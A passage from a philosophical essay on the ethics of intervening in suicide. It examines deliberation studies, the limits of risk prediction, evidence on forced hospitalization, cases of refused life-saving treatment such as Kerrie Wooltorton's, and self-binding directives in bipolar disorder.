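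The ambivalent group matters most for the moral argument. An ambivalent person still cares about something that living makes possible, so Cholbi's theory can apply to them. But ambivalence does not prove that a choice isn't autonomous. People often marry or emigrate with mixed feelings, and few people think this entitles others to stop them.

### How long people deliberate

Another popular claim is that a quarter of people who attempt suicide deliberate for less than five minutes. It comes from *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (Simon, Swann and colleagues, 2001), a study of 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston who had survived nearly lethal attempts. Of these, 24 percent said they had made the attempt less than five minutes after deciding to.

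The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health gives a finer breakdown, in which another 24 percent took 5 to 19 minutes and 23 percent took between 20 minutes and an hour. Tarasenko-Struc repeats these figures. They do not appear in the 2001 paper, which divides the answers only at five minutes. More importantly, both sources describe them as times spent deliberating, but the interviewers asked how long people had waited after deciding. A man who thinks about leaving his job for a year, makes up his mind at lunch and resigns an hour later has deliberated for much longer than an hour. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have made plans before they decided.

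Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, came closer to measuring deliberation. They interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck within three days of an attempt, and 47.6 percent said that their first current thought of suicide came ten minutes or less before the attempt. "Current" here refers only to the latest episode. Two thirds of the patients had made an earlier attempt, so for most of them the thought was not new.

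Studies that track people's thoughts as they happen also suggest that the most intense periods of suicidal thinking are short. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that in a study led about fifteen years earlier by the Harvard psychologist Matthew Nock, most volunteers' suicidal thoughts passed within an hour. In newer research, which sometimes questioned volunteers every ten minutes, a desire to die best predicted an intention to act within about the next two or three hours.

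This is probably the best evidence in favour of the stranger intervening. If the danger is often greatest for only minutes or hours, holding someone back or staying with them for that long can help a great deal. A short peak in danger is much weaker evidence that the choice is not the person's own. A firefighter may decide in seconds to enter a burning house, but the decision can still express what she has valued for years.

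### What survivors cannot show about those who died

These interviews include only people who survived. Carroll and colleagues report that about half of the people who die by suicide had harmed themselves before. The other half could not have taken part in a study of survivors, so nobody knows what they would have said a week later had they survived.

Some evidence suggests that those who died were more determined on average. In Innsbruck, the patients who took longer than ten minutes had stronger suicidal intent, and Suominen and colleagues found only one significant predictor of later suicide, which was strong intent. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* (2024) describes some deaths as impulsive but many others as clearly premeditated, often without even the people closest to the person knowing.

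However, Simon and colleagues found that the impulsive attempts in Houston were as medically serious as the others. They suspect that impulsive decisions are more common among people who die than among the survivors they interviewed. It would therefore be a mistake to assume either that the dead would have felt as the survivors did or that they had all reached a settled decision. A bereaved family usually cannot know which was true of the person they lost.

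### Why prediction fails

In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from fifty years of research on risk factors and found that the known factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. As a result, Sjöstrand and Eyal (2023) write in *The phantasm of zero suicide*, many of the people who die by suicide would have counted as low risk in a doctor's assessment, while the overwhelming majority of those who count as high risk do not die by suicide.

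Suicide is hard to predict partly because it is rare. Suppose that 50 of a clinic's 10,000 patients will die by suicide, and that a test flags half of them along with 10 percent of the other patients. The test flags 1,020 people, of whom 25 will die by suicide and 995 will not, so it is right about only about 2.5 percent of the people it flags. It also misses the other 25 people who will die.

The people the test flags are about five times as likely to die by suicide as the average patient. That is a good reason to phone them or offer them an early appointment, but not to confine them. Even if confinement prevented all 25 deaths, the clinic would have to confine about 41 people for each life saved. If it prevented only five, the clinic would have to confine 204 people for each life saved.

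Suppose again that one preventable death is 1,000 times as bad as one day of unwanted confinement. Confining everyone the test flags would then be worth it for at most 24 days if it prevented all 25 deaths, and at most four days if it prevented five. The same weights seemed to justify much longer confinement for the person the stranger holds back, because that calculation assumed the person would otherwise die.

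Better tests may be coming. Nock's group forecast 75 percent of suicide attempts before they happened, according to Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance*, though attempts are much more common than deaths, which makes them easier to forecast. Reducing false alarms would improve the clinic's test far more than catching more deaths. If the test caught 75 percent of the deaths and still gave false alarms for 10 percent of the other patients, only about 3.6 percent of the people it flagged would have died. If it cut false alarms to 1 percent, it would flag about 125 people even if it caught only half of the deaths, and one in five of those people would have died.

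### What intervention does

Being stopped in a crisis, accepting treatment and being admitted to hospital by force are very different experiences, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

In *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt* (2026), Cliffe, Katsampa and colleagues interviewed people whom friends, strangers or emergency workers had interrupted. The abstract lists 28 participants, but the method section lists 21. Some had been angry at the time and were relieved later. Others said being stopped had made them more determined in the moment, and some had injuries from rough handling. Several spoke warmly of strangers who had just talked to them calmly about ordinary things, such as a holiday, and one said, "I did feel different, I felt better."

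The researchers did not interview anyone who had suicidal thoughts in the past month, so they probably heard from too few people who still resented being stopped. They also read online forums, where some people expressed that resentment. Interviews like these cannot show how common each reaction is, but they support talking first whenever there is time. They also suggest that needless force can defeat the purpose of the intervention as well as wrong the person.

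The largest body of evidence on treatment is a meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues of over 1,100 randomized trials. Cholbi summarizes it in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2025), reporting that the benefits were very modest, that common treatments hardly differed from one another, and that the most widely used ones, including medication and popular talking therapies, did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths.

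This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that treatment is useless. Suppose a trial gives 500 patients a new treatment and another 500 ordinary care. If 1.6 percent of patients normally die by suicide within a year, we would expect eight deaths with ordinary care and four with a treatment that halved the risk. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Combining trials helps, but many are small and short. Treatment can also relieve depression or pain, which is a good reason to accept it whatever its effect on suicide.

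Trials of this kind mostly enrol people who agree to take part, so they provide little evidence about compulsory admission. Researchers also cannot learn much by comparing patients who are admitted with those who are sent home, because doctors try to admit the people in most danger.

Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy avoided this problem in a 2025 study. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, chance largely determines which doctor evaluates a patient for involuntary hospitalization, and some doctors commit many more patients than others do. This allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of hospitalization on borderline patients, whom some doctors would commit and others would not. Hospitalization nearly doubled these patients' chance of dying by suicide or from drugs in the following three months. The researchers found signs that it also disrupted patients' work and housing,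 which may partly explain the increase.

The result comes from one county and does not cover patients whom every doctor would have admitted. For those patients, a short stay may well save lives. But doctors who are unsure usually see admission as the cautious choice, and the advice to err on the side of life doesn't help them if admission itself makes death more likely.

### Cholbi's three conditions

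Cholbi uses evidence of this kind against what he calls the Paternalistic Presumption. According to this presumption, whenever someone has suicidal thoughts, makes plans or acts on them, other people have sufficient reason to intervene for that person's own good, and anyone who thinks they should hold back has to prove it. He grants for the sake of argument that paternalism can be justified in principle, but thinks it has to meet three conditions:

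- the person is in fact likely to attempt suicide;
- the measure works, and works better than measures the person would agree to;
- the measure makes the person's life as a whole go better.

He argues that many interventions fail at least one of them. Prediction is unreliable, and he cites evidence that treatment is more likely to work when the patient consents. Involuntary hospitalization can also traumatize people and cause them to lose jobs and friendships, and some of these harms are associated with suicidal thoughts.

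The evidence about consent is weaker than it looks, because patients who accept treatment probably differ from those who refuse it. Those who accept may be less ill or more hopeful that treatment will help, and might have done better anyway.

Requiring that an attempt be likely also seems too strict for mild measures. A 2 percent chance of a fire justifies clearing a building for ten minutes, but not closing it for a year. Similarly, a small risk of suicide could justify a slight interference, such as a doctor phoning a patient who has asked not to be called. The more a measure interferes with a person's choices, the more likely an attempt should have to be to justify it.

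Cholbi's 2013 defense of a defeasible permission to intervene is mostly compatible with his later position. The presumption he rejects covers everyone who has suicidal thoughts, most of whom will never make an attempt. The stranger sees an attempt about to happen and has no time to seek consent, and Seiden's findings make it reasonable to hope that the person has a good deal of life ahead. The stranger can therefore probably meet all three conditions, whereas a hospital that confines a patient because of a risk score often cannot.

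### Zero suicide or soft group paternalism

Sweden's parliament adopted a "vision zero" for suicide in 2008, and the 2012 American national strategy promoted zero suicide as an "aspirational goal" for healthcare systems. The psychiatrist Mike Smith argues in *Suicide Risk Assessments* that hospitals should give up both the goal and the standardized risk assessments that go with it. He thinks these assessments amount to a screening programme that nobody has held to the usual ethical standards for screening.

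Sjöstrand and Eyal object that a goal of zero suicides implies that every suicide is preventable. Families and staff may then blame themselves for deaths that nobody could have foreseen. The goal also gives authorities a reason to adopt measures that burden many people for each death they prevent. Sjöstrand and Eyal imagine adding traces of lithium to drinking water. Even if this halved the suicide rate, about 17,000 people would have to drink the water for each death it prevented, so mild side effects could add up to a serious harm.

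Supporters of the zero-suicide goal reply that nobody means it literally and that aiming at zero saves lives. Sjöstrand and Eyal accept that an unrealistic goal can be worth having if it leads to specific, effective measures. But they point out that Swedish suicide rates have hardly changed since 2008, while rates in comparable European countries have fallen. This doesn't support the goal, but it is only weak evidence against it, since suicide rates depend on many other things.

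Their alternative begins with measures worth taking anyway, such as better mental healthcare, a stronger social safety net and decent working conditions. They would allow coercion when it is truly necessary to stop someone who probably lacks decision-making capacity, especially if treatment could restore it. For the population as a whole, they defend "soft group paternalism", which permits limited restrictions on everyone to protect the people whose choices are not autonomous.

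A cooling-off period for expensive loans makes every borrower wait two weeks, including those who have read the contract carefully, because some borrowers signed under pressure and the lender cannot tell which ones. Sjöstrand and Eyal similarly favour making the means of suicide harder to reach quickly, without always making them unavailable. The delay gives people time to think again or call a helpline, and it does not require anyone to predict who is in danger.

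A clear-headed person who has to wait could object that their reasoning is sound, so the restriction is not soft paternalism in their case. The reply must be that the wait burdens them only slightly and greatly protects others. This is convincing for a delay that most people will never notice. It would not justify confining the 995 patients whom the clinic's test flagged by mistake, because each of them would lose far more than a little time.

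## Two patients who refuse life-saving treatment

A father of young children is losing blood quickly and will probably die without a transfusion. He refuses one because he is a Jehovah's Witness and believes he would lose eternal salvation by accepting it. In the same hospital, another patient refuses treatment after a suicide attempt. Both speak clearly, understand what the staff tell them and know that they will die if the staff comply.

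Doctors usually accept the father's refusal. According to Tarasenko-Struc, the standard of care in the United States strongly favours treating the other patient, even when that patient appears to have decision-making capacity. Hospital staff can talk to both patients, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for them than for the stranger who held someone back. If both patients pass the same test of capacity, the hospital needs another reason to force treatment on only one of them.

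Anyone who finds these cases close to their own situation can get support at any hour by calling 988 in the United States and Canada or 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

### The four principles of medical ethics

Doctors often analyse such cases with four principles that the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous:

- respect for autonomy;
- beneficence, or doing good;
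- non-maleficence, or not doing harm;
- justice, which covers the fair sharing of resources, people's rights and respect for morally acceptable laws.

Each principle is prima facie in Ross's sense, so it always counts but the others can outweigh it. Unlike Ross's own list, this one includes respect for autonomy.

In *Ethics needs principles—four can encompass the rest* (2003), the British doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon compared the four principles to the four nucleotides of DNA. He thinks the principles, alone or combined, can explain every moral norm that applies to everyone, and he invited critics to find a counterexample. He does not think they settle every conflict or determine whom a doctor should benefit and how much.

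Macklin (2003), in *Applying the four principles*, explains Gillon's argument that benefiting the patient and respecting his autonomy do not conflict in the usual version of the Jehovah's Witness case. The patient considers losing salvation worse than dying, so withholding blood both respects his choice and benefits him by his own values.

Macklin finds this compelling on the facts Gillon assumes, but she then supposes that the patient has four children, an unemployed wife and very little life insurance, and that his family will lose its health cover if he dies. Accepting his refusal may then do more harm than good. She adds that church elders might tell members to avoid hospitals if doctors overrode refusals, although this seems to be a reason not to override him. She would still follow the patient's assessment, because doctors owe more to their patients than to anyone else.

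### Gillon's "first among equals"

Alastair Campbell, who favours a virtue-based approach to ethics, put a similar case to Gillon. If a father's wife and young children depend on his earnings, Campbell asked, why should autonomy "trump non-maleficence and (perhaps) justice"? The question was fair, since none of the four principles was supposed to rank above the others.

Gillon answered that autonomy should prevail. His main reason was that a system allowing compulsory treatment of competent adults would do "far more harm than good". He accepted that overriding one particular father's refusal might greatly benefit the people around him.

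This is a good reason to leave the father alone, but it justifies a policy of accepting refusals by the total harms and benefits to everyone affected, not by the priority of autonomy. If compulsory transfusions for parents of young children did more good than harm, the same reasoning would support them. Feinberg pointed out that Mill's defence of liberty had this weakness too.

The balance of good and harm may also differ between patients. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, so a policy of treating them might do more good than harm even if a policy of forced transfusions would not. But fear of forced treatment could keep some people from seeking help. Gillon's main reason therefore can't justify respecting the second patient's refusal without a separate calculation, which is mostly about harm.

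He gives three further reasons for calling respect for autonomy "first among equals". Autonomy makes any morality possible. Doing good to people requires finding out what they count as good. Justice also requires respect for their views, for instance through democratic control of the laws that tax them. He illustrates the second reason with his own diet. He knows he would be healthier if he ate less bacon fat and cheese, but he doubts that the world would be better if somebody made him.

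The first reason shows that autonomy is precious, but not that it should always take priority. A bakery can do nothing without electricity, yet it may sensibly spend less on electricity to pay for flour. The other two reasons show that autonomy is part of beneficence and justice, which doesn't make it more important than they are.

Dawson and Garrard's *In defence of moral imperialism* objected in 2006 that the claim makes little sense if the principles are to remain prima facie. They held that the four principles are equal and that only judgement about the particular case can decide which prevails. They also thought Gillon's reasons might support the opposite ranking. If respecting autonomy matters because it promotes people's good, perhaps their good matters more than their autonomy.

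Gillon could reply that calling autonomy "first" only means that it usually carries more weight. He already accepts that preventing enough harm to others can justify overriding autonomy, and he calls his own emphasis on it "doubtless idiosyncratic". Other people and cultures may legitimately strike a different balance. This reply probably answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves the strength of the presumption for autonomy unspecified, so it is little help to a doctor whose patient is refusing treatment now.

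### Kerrie Wooltorton

In September 2007, Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old woman, came to a hospital in Norwich, England, after a suicide attempt. *Legal and ethical aspects of refusing medical treatment after a suicide attempt* (Ryan and Callaghan, 2010) reports that she brought a letter, dated three days earlier, which refused life-saving treatment and asked only for comfort. She had written that she called the ambulance because she did not want to die alone. When staff questioned her, she referred them to the letter. The doctors concluded that she had capacity and did not give her life-saving treatment. She died two days later.

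The consultant, Alexander Heaton, told the inquest that he could have treated her by force but felt "it would have been assault". The Lowestoft Journal reports that he had taken a second opinion from another consultant and consulted the hospital's medical director and legal adviser. In September 2009, the coroner, William Armstrong, found that she had capacity and that treating her without her consent would have been unlawful.

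Her history made this finding controversial. She had a diagnosis of emotionally unstable personality disorder, also called borderline personality disorder, and doctors had previously detained her under mental health law. In the year before her death, she had accepted life-saving treatment up to nine times.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 has governed these decisions in England and Wales since 2007. It presumes that adults have capacity and allows them to make unwise decisions. *Problems of Control* sets out a test under which a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision.

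Doctors treat a patient who lacks capacity according to that patient's best interests, unless the patient has refused the treatment in a valid advance decision. The press described Wooltorton's letter as a living will, but it would have been decisive only if she had lacked capacity when she arrived. The doctors thought she could still decide, so her refusal that day determined whether they could treat her.

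Under this Act, neither Wooltorton nor the father needs a good reason for refusing, but the Mental Health Act 1983 treats them differently. Readers who responded to Sheila McLean's article *Live and let die* (2009) in the *British Medical Journal* argued that doctors could have considered detaining Wooltorton under the 1983 Act. The doctors might then have treated the physical consequences of her disorder whether or not she had capacity. Doctors could not use the 1983 Act on the father merely because of his religion. One of these readers added that the ethics of treating a person with capacity against their will "is quite another question".

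### Could she weigh the decision?

Most of the dispute was about whether Wooltorton could use and weigh the information. One response to *Live and let die* pointed out that the coroner's notes did not mention a psychiatric assessment. Another explained how a depressed person can appear to pass every part of the test. She may understand and remember everything the doctor says, but give bad news too much weight and good news too little. Brandt likewise argued that depression distorts people's view of their future.

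Ayre, Owen and Moran (2017), in *Mental capacity and borderline personality disorder*, find that clinicians apply the Act inconsistently to people with this diagnosis. They think this is partly because clinicians fail to recognise that intense, unstable emotions can make information very hard to use and weigh. However, a diagnosis cannot show that a particular patient had this difficulty on a particular day.

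Even Wooltorton's call for an ambulance can be read in two ways. Ryan and Callaghan suspect that it showed some ambivalence, since she knew the crew might take her to people who would treat her. She had also apparently decided to get on with life after her earlier attempts, and nobody established what had changed. *Choice, deliberation, violence*, a paper on personality disorder, also says that people who contact services are often not committed to dying. But it treats Wooltorton's case differently because she had said in advance that she did not want life-saving treatment.

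Ryan and Callaghan conclude that her doctors could only guess whether she had capacity. In the letter, she did not explain how she had reached her decision, and she asked staff not to question her at length. They recommend that doctors who remain uncertain give urgent treatment while asking a court for a ruling. Two psychiatrists responding to McLean similarly wrote that most doctors treat when in doubt, because the consequences of saving a life are "at least reversible". Another reader doubted that it would have been humane to start aggressive treatment and perhaps withdraw it later. That reader also thought that another crisis was foreseeable after so many, and that doctors should have recognised and treated any depression much sooner.

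This last point matters whatever one thinks of the decision. By the time Wooltorton reached the hospital, the doctors had only bad options. BMJ's *Can Saving a Life be the Wrong Thing to Do?* (2009), a post on a medical ethics blog, defends their choice but insists that they had a very good moral reason for each option. It argues that guidelines "would not have solved the moral problem".

### Intention, cause and evidence

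The father wants to live and would gladly accept a treatment that did not involve blood, while the patient who has attempted suicide may want to die. Doctors do not normally make a patient's right to refuse treatment depend on wanting to live. For example, a patient may decline a ventilator precisely because she no longer wants to go on. This counts against the view, held by many people, that the difference in intention is enough to justify treating only the second patient.

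One reader of *Live and let die* instead appealed to what caused the danger. American and Canadian authorities have let patients refuse life-sustaining care when the patients did not cause the condition that will kill them. Such a refusal lets an illness take its natural course, unlike a refusal after a suicide attempt.

In a reply that Tarasenko-Struc reports, Cholbi compares a woman who has injured herself because she is suicidal with a man who is suicidal because of injuries from an accident. Most people think the man may refuse life-sustaining treatment. Cholbi finds it arbitrary to deny the woman the same right just because her wish to die came before the injury. A motorcyclist who crashes through his own recklessness can still refuse an operation, so people do not normally forfeit the right by causing their own injuries.

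The cause can still help show whether a refusal is settled. A recent suicide attempt is a reason to suspect that the patient is in a crisis that may pass, while a refusal like the father's usually comes with evidence of a settled belief. Ryan and Callaghan note that Jehovah's Witnesses typically refuse blood in carefully prepared and witnessed documents, whereas people often write suicide notes alone and on impulse.

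This is the best ground for treating the two patients differently, but it concerns what the staff know about each of them. It doesn't show that only one group has a right to refuse. The father's refusal needs checking too. Macklin mentions anecdotal reports of Witnesses who refuse blood in front of relatives or a church elder but accept it when a doctor speaks to them alone. If that happens, the doctor has found out what the patient wants without overriding anyone.

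### Always, never or sometimes

Tarasenko-Struc examines two extreme positions on patients who refuse emergency treatment after a suicide attempt. He uses "stabilising" a patient to mean removing the immediate danger of death or other severe harm.

One argument for always stabilising patients is that emergency staff often lack their history, and a patient may die while staff assess capacity. Another is that even a patient with capacity may be acting on a wish that will not last. If so, treatment could be soft paternalism, and could even respect what the patient values more deeply.

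The case for never stabilising a suicidal patient who has capacity is that other competent adults may refuse treatment, so making an exception for suicidal people is a double standard. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that being glad to be alive later does not show that the patient's first decision was wrong, since desires can simply change. Tarasenko-Struc replies that some of these patients never had a stable desire to die. He adds that doctors outside the emergency department don't immediately accept a refusal that will end a life. They look for signs that it is rash, and if they find any, they try to persuade the patient to reconsider.

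He rejects both positions, partly because of a patient he calls C. C is a 60-year-old man at the start of a long prison sentence. He has lived with depression and post-traumatic stress disorder since childhood, is estranged from his only living relative and often suffers violence from others in prison. He has repeatedly attempted suicide and consistently refuses treatment afterwards. The emergency and psychiatric teams know him and agree that he has capacity.

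Tarasenko-Struc holds that staff should err on the side of stabilising unless the patient has a valid advance refusal or meets four conditions:

- **Capacity:** the patient has the capacity to refuse life-sustaining care.
- **Stability:** the wish to die is strong and persistent, and the patient endorses it on reflection.
- **Rationality:** the wish is a rational response to circumstances that the patient finds unbearable and that no reasonably tolerable intervention is likely to change.
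- **Safety:** staff have strong evidence for all this and can obtain it without endangering the patient.

A patient who meets all four conditions has a right not to be stabilised, and overriding the refusal is at least prima facie wrong. In a note he calls the conditions sufficient but not necessary, so a patient who fails one may still have the right. This fits awkwardly with his instruction to stabilise every other patient who has no advance refusal. Perhaps he means that staff should sometimes treat a patient who has the right, because they cannot tell that the patient has it.

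### Who judges that a life is unbearable?

The rationality condition seems to ask doctors to decide whether a patient's life is worth living. Tarasenko-Struc tries to avoid this by making the reasons depend on what the patient now stably cares about. On this reading, a doctor who thinks a life of watching old films is empty must not use that opinion against a patient who loves them. The doctor asks only whether the patient's wish makes sense in light of the patient's own values, much as Cholbi's theory takes people's ends as given.

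This helps, but an outsider still has to judge which treatments are too burdensome to count, how likely improvement must be and whether the patient's reasons are sufficient. Two doctors could agree about everything a patient values and still disagree about whether another six months of treatment is too much to ask.

C's life is unbearable largely because of violence that a prison ought to prevent. Tarasenko-Struc counts non-medical help as an intervention, so moving C somewhere safe should count too. Unless the authorities have seriously tried this, it is hard to see how anyone could know that his circumstances will not change. If they could protect him and have not, his situation is hopeless only because other people are failing to act, and safety is the most urgent thing anyone owes him.

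The condition also requires more of C than anyone requires of the father, who doesn't have to show that his life is unbearable or that his belief about blood is rational. As Ryan and Callaghan explain, his reasoning has to follow from his starting points, but other people don't have to share them. Tarasenko-Struc mentions the complaint that always stabilising suicidal patients applies a double standard to them, and his own condition appears to keep a milder double standard.

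He could defend it as a test of whether the wish is the patient's own, because a wish that makes no sense by the patient's values may come from illness. But then it is evidence about capacity and stability, not a separate condition. If it is a separate condition, a doctor who accepts C's refusal has to agree that C has sufficient reason to die. That is a terrible thing to tell a patient, and prejudice about the lives of prisoners or disabled people could make a doctor agree too easily. A doctor who accepts the father's refusal doesn't have to judge the worth of his life.

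### The right against bodily invasion

Tarasenko-Struc thinks autonomy alone does not explain what is wrong with forcing treatment on a competent patient. When the treatment enters the body, the main wrong is bodily invasion, which means crossing the physical boundary of a person's body without consent. Forcing a transfusion on the father is an invasion because a needle and another person's blood enter his body. Holding a patient's arm to stop her from leaving may violate her autonomy, but it is not an invasion.

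If he is right, the hospital needs a stronger justification than the stranger did, because the stranger only held a person back, while surgeons may have to cut the patient open. He also uses this distinction to answer doctors who object on grounds of conscience to letting a suicidal patient refuse treatment. A doctor who declines to perform an abortion does not enter anyone's body, but a doctor who forces treatment on a patient does.

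Bodily integrity gives no reason to treat the father and the second patient differently. A patient no more waives the right against invasion by acting on a wish to die than by joining a church. But the right is not absolute. Tarasenko-Struc holds that a patient also has a right not to be left to die because of a passing wish, or one she lacks the capacity to form. These two rights can conflict, and he tries to specify, with four conditions, when the right against invasion prevails.

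It is less clear that bodily integrity is a separate value rather than an especially important part of autonomy. He himself describes a bodily invasion as a particularly serious violation of autonomy because it happens without consent. A patient with severe dementia offers a better test. Suppose she cannot make any decisions about her treatment, but pulls her arm away whenever a nurse brings a needle. If tablets would work nearly as well, the nurse should surely use them. Part of the reason is that needles frighten her, but many people would think it also matters in itself that staff not pierce her skin unnecessarily. If they are right, there is a reason to respect her body that does not depend on her capacity to choose.

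Adding this value makes the decision harder, because staff now have three things to weigh. It also affects what they owe afterwards. Tarasenko-Struc thinks that staff who wrongly stabilise a patient usually deserve sympathy rather than blame, since they had to act quickly and could hardly know what was right. This excuses the act without making it permissible. The firefighters who broke down the door acted rightly and so needed no excuse, but their act still gave the tenant a claim to compensation.

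### More proof when more is at stake

Many courts and clinicians use a risk-related standard of capacity, which is stricter when a decision is more dangerous. Ryan and Callaghan describe a version in which a patient needs a higher level of capacity to make a decision with graver consequences. Tarasenko-Struc describes one in which the required level stays the same, but doctors need stronger evidence that the patient meets it.

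The first version has the strange implication that the father might understand a transfusion well enough to accept it but not well enough to refuse it, although the information is the same in both cases. Some decisions, such as selling a house, are harder to understand than others, but accepting a transfusion and refusing one both require weighing the same two options. If doctors question his capacity only when he refuses, they are partly testing his answer, which brings a judgement about harm into what was supposed to be a test of autonomy. Questioning only refusals also fits badly with the rule that an unwise decision does not prove incapacity.

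The version about evidence is easier to defend. A skydiver checks a parachute more carefully than an umbrella, although "it will open" means the same for both. Let q be the probability that a patient has capacity, L the harm of accepting a refusal from a patient who lacks it, and W the wrong of forcing treatment on a patient who has it. Accepting the refusal is the better risk when

q × W > (1 − q) × L, or equivalently q > L ÷ (L + W).

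If wrongly accepting a refusal is as bad as wrongly overriding it, staff need to be more than 50 percent sure that the patient has capacity before they accept it. If wrongly accepting it is nine times as bad, they need to be more than 90 percent sure, and if it is 99 times as bad, more than 99 percent, even though the patient's state of mind is the same in each case.

Whoever applies the formula still has to judge harm, and does so by choosing L and W. By the father's own values, an unwanted transfusion may be worse than death, in which case W is larger than L and moderate evidence of capacity is enough. A doctor who thinks that death is by far the greatest harm will demand near certainty and may never get it. Staff who use the doctor's values while claiming only to test the father's understanding are hiding their reason from him, and perhaps from themselves.

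Staff cannot simply rely on the values of the patient who has attempted suicide, because the crisis may have disturbed those values. The father's years of church membership, and perhaps a document he signed while well, are evidence of his values apart from this refusal. This difference gives staff a fair reason to examine the suicidal patient's refusal more closely and to treat that patient in the meantime.

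But it must be possible for some patient to satisfy them. Suppose that C has moved to a safe prison, that doctors have offered him every reasonable treatment, and that psychiatrists who have known him for years still find that he has capacity. If the hospital still asks for more proof, it has really stopped assessing his capacity and decided that his death would be too great a harm to allow. That may be a good reason to treat him, but it is hard paternalism, and the staff should tell him that this is their reason.

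## Asking in advance to be treated against one's will

Marta has bipolar disorder, with long periods of good health between episodes of mania and depression. In her last two manic episodes she hardly slept, gave away most of her savings and refused all treatment until she was very ill. Once she has recovered, she and her psychiatrist sign a document saying that if she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights and starts giving money away, the hospital is to admit her and medicate her for up to three weeks, even if she refuses. A year later, both happen. Marta says that she has never felt better, that signing was a mistake and that she will not go to the hospital.

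Psychiatrists and lawyers call such a document a self-binding directive. According to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, it differs from other advance directives because the signer agrees beforehand to involuntary treatment and cannot revoke the agreement in the circumstances it covers.

A self-binding directive is also called a Ulysses contract. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, recall how Homer's Ulysses heard the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, by having his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Like Marta, he foresaw that he would change his mind and said in advance which of his instructions to follow. But his crew had no doubt that the song had caused his pleas, whereas Marta's psychiatrist has to judge whether mania explains hers. The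 crew also only had to keep rowing, because Ulysses was already tied up when he began to plead, while the hospital staff have to fetch Marta and perhaps inject her.

### A conflict within autonomy

If the staff treat Marta, they respect the choice she made last year and override the one she is making now. If they leave her alone, they do the reverse. Both are her own choices about her own life, so ranking autonomy above every other value doesn't tell the staff what to do. Sophie also had to choose between options supported by the same value, but her reasons for saving each child were equally strong. Marta's two choices differ in ways that might make one count for more.

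Treating Marta might not be paternalism. She consented when she signed the directive but refuses now, and people disagree about which of these counts. The same difficulty arises if we think of the directive as a promise. The psychiatrist promised Marta that she would be treated, and a person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it. Marta is trying to do that, but the psychiatrist doubts that she is currently able to.

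The directive also resembles Mill's slavery contract, since both involve a person trying to bind their later self. But Mill's worry about a slave trapped for years in a condition he hates hardly applies to Marta, who binds herself for three weeks, can withdraw the directive when she is well, and signed it partly so that she could run her own life again.

### Which choice should prevail?

The simplest proposal is to follow the choice that Marta made with decision-making capacity. If mania has left her unable to weigh the loss of her savings, there is less reason to respect her refusal than her directive. This is a good reason to follow the directive, but few legal systems always follow the earlier choice. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch patients can refuse treatment in advance, but that doctors may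 override the refusal if a mental health condition makes the patient dangerous to themselves or others and the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care. A Dutch patient's advance request for treatment can therefore override a later refusal, while an advance refusal made with just as much capacity may be overridden. Anyone who defends both rules is relying on the prevention of harm as well as on autonomy.

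Marta could also have had capacity when she signed the directive and still not have foreseen her present situation. Suppose she is sleeping badly because she sits up at night with her sick brother, and the money is for his rent. Her behaviour fits the wording of the directive, but she presumably didn't have this kind of case in mind.

One could instead ask, as Sneddon would, which choice expresses Marta's deeper values. Van Melle and colleagues note that people in manic or psychotic episodes sometimes act against values they hold deeply, and Marta's years of careful saving are good evidence of what she values deeply. But somebody has to decide which values are deep. One respondent to the survey in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) wrote that mania made them happy and productive and moved their life on "in important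 ways".

Values that last are not necessarily deeper either, because the values a person holds during an episode can return with every episode. Another person in the survey wrote that the same suicidal thoughts came back each time and seemed to be "my true desires", and wanted others to follow the plan made while well. How Marta holds her values may be more revealing. When well, she can talk about what she enjoys in mania and still decide against it. If she can't consider the reasons against it at all when manic, that is a reason to trust the directive, but also a reason to doubt that she can weigh information. The test of deeper values therefore depends largely on capacity.

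Predicting that Marta will later be glad of treatment adds little to her directive as a reason to treat her. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients said afterwards that their involuntary treatment had been justified. But the treatment may have shaped that approval, and if nobody treated Marta, she might approve of going untreated for as long as the mania lasted. Her own record is better evidence than any average, since she looked back on two episodes and decided that she wanted earlier treatment next time, but the directive already records that decision.

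On the other side, the nurses may have to hold down Marta as she is today, not as she was when she calmly signed the directive. This matters somewhat even if she lacks capacity, just as it matters when a patient with dementia pulls her arm away from a needle. But when Marta recovers, she will have to live without her savings. If today's Marta is a separate enough person from the woman who signed that the directive can't bind her, it is hard to see what entitles her to give away that woman's money.

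If they are the same person, she lives with the drawbacks of both options, and she has been through enough admissions to compare them. Her distress still affects how the staff should carry out the directive. They should offer tablets before resorting to an injection and let her sister come with her. If the only free bed is on a far harsher ward than any she has known, they should also doubt that she agreed to be treated there.

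### What people with bipolar disorder said

In October 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed an online survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of those who completed it, 932 reported that a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. Respondents read that some people think a "self-binding statement" is a good idea, and that in such a statement a person asks others to respect their advance care plan even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. When asked whether they thought this was a good idea, 77 percent said definitely or probably yes, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent said no.

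Gergel and colleagues then asked respondents why. They set aside 56 answers that left it unclear whether the person had understood the idea, and sorted the other 565 by the reasons people gave. Many people gave more than one.

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is distorted when unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
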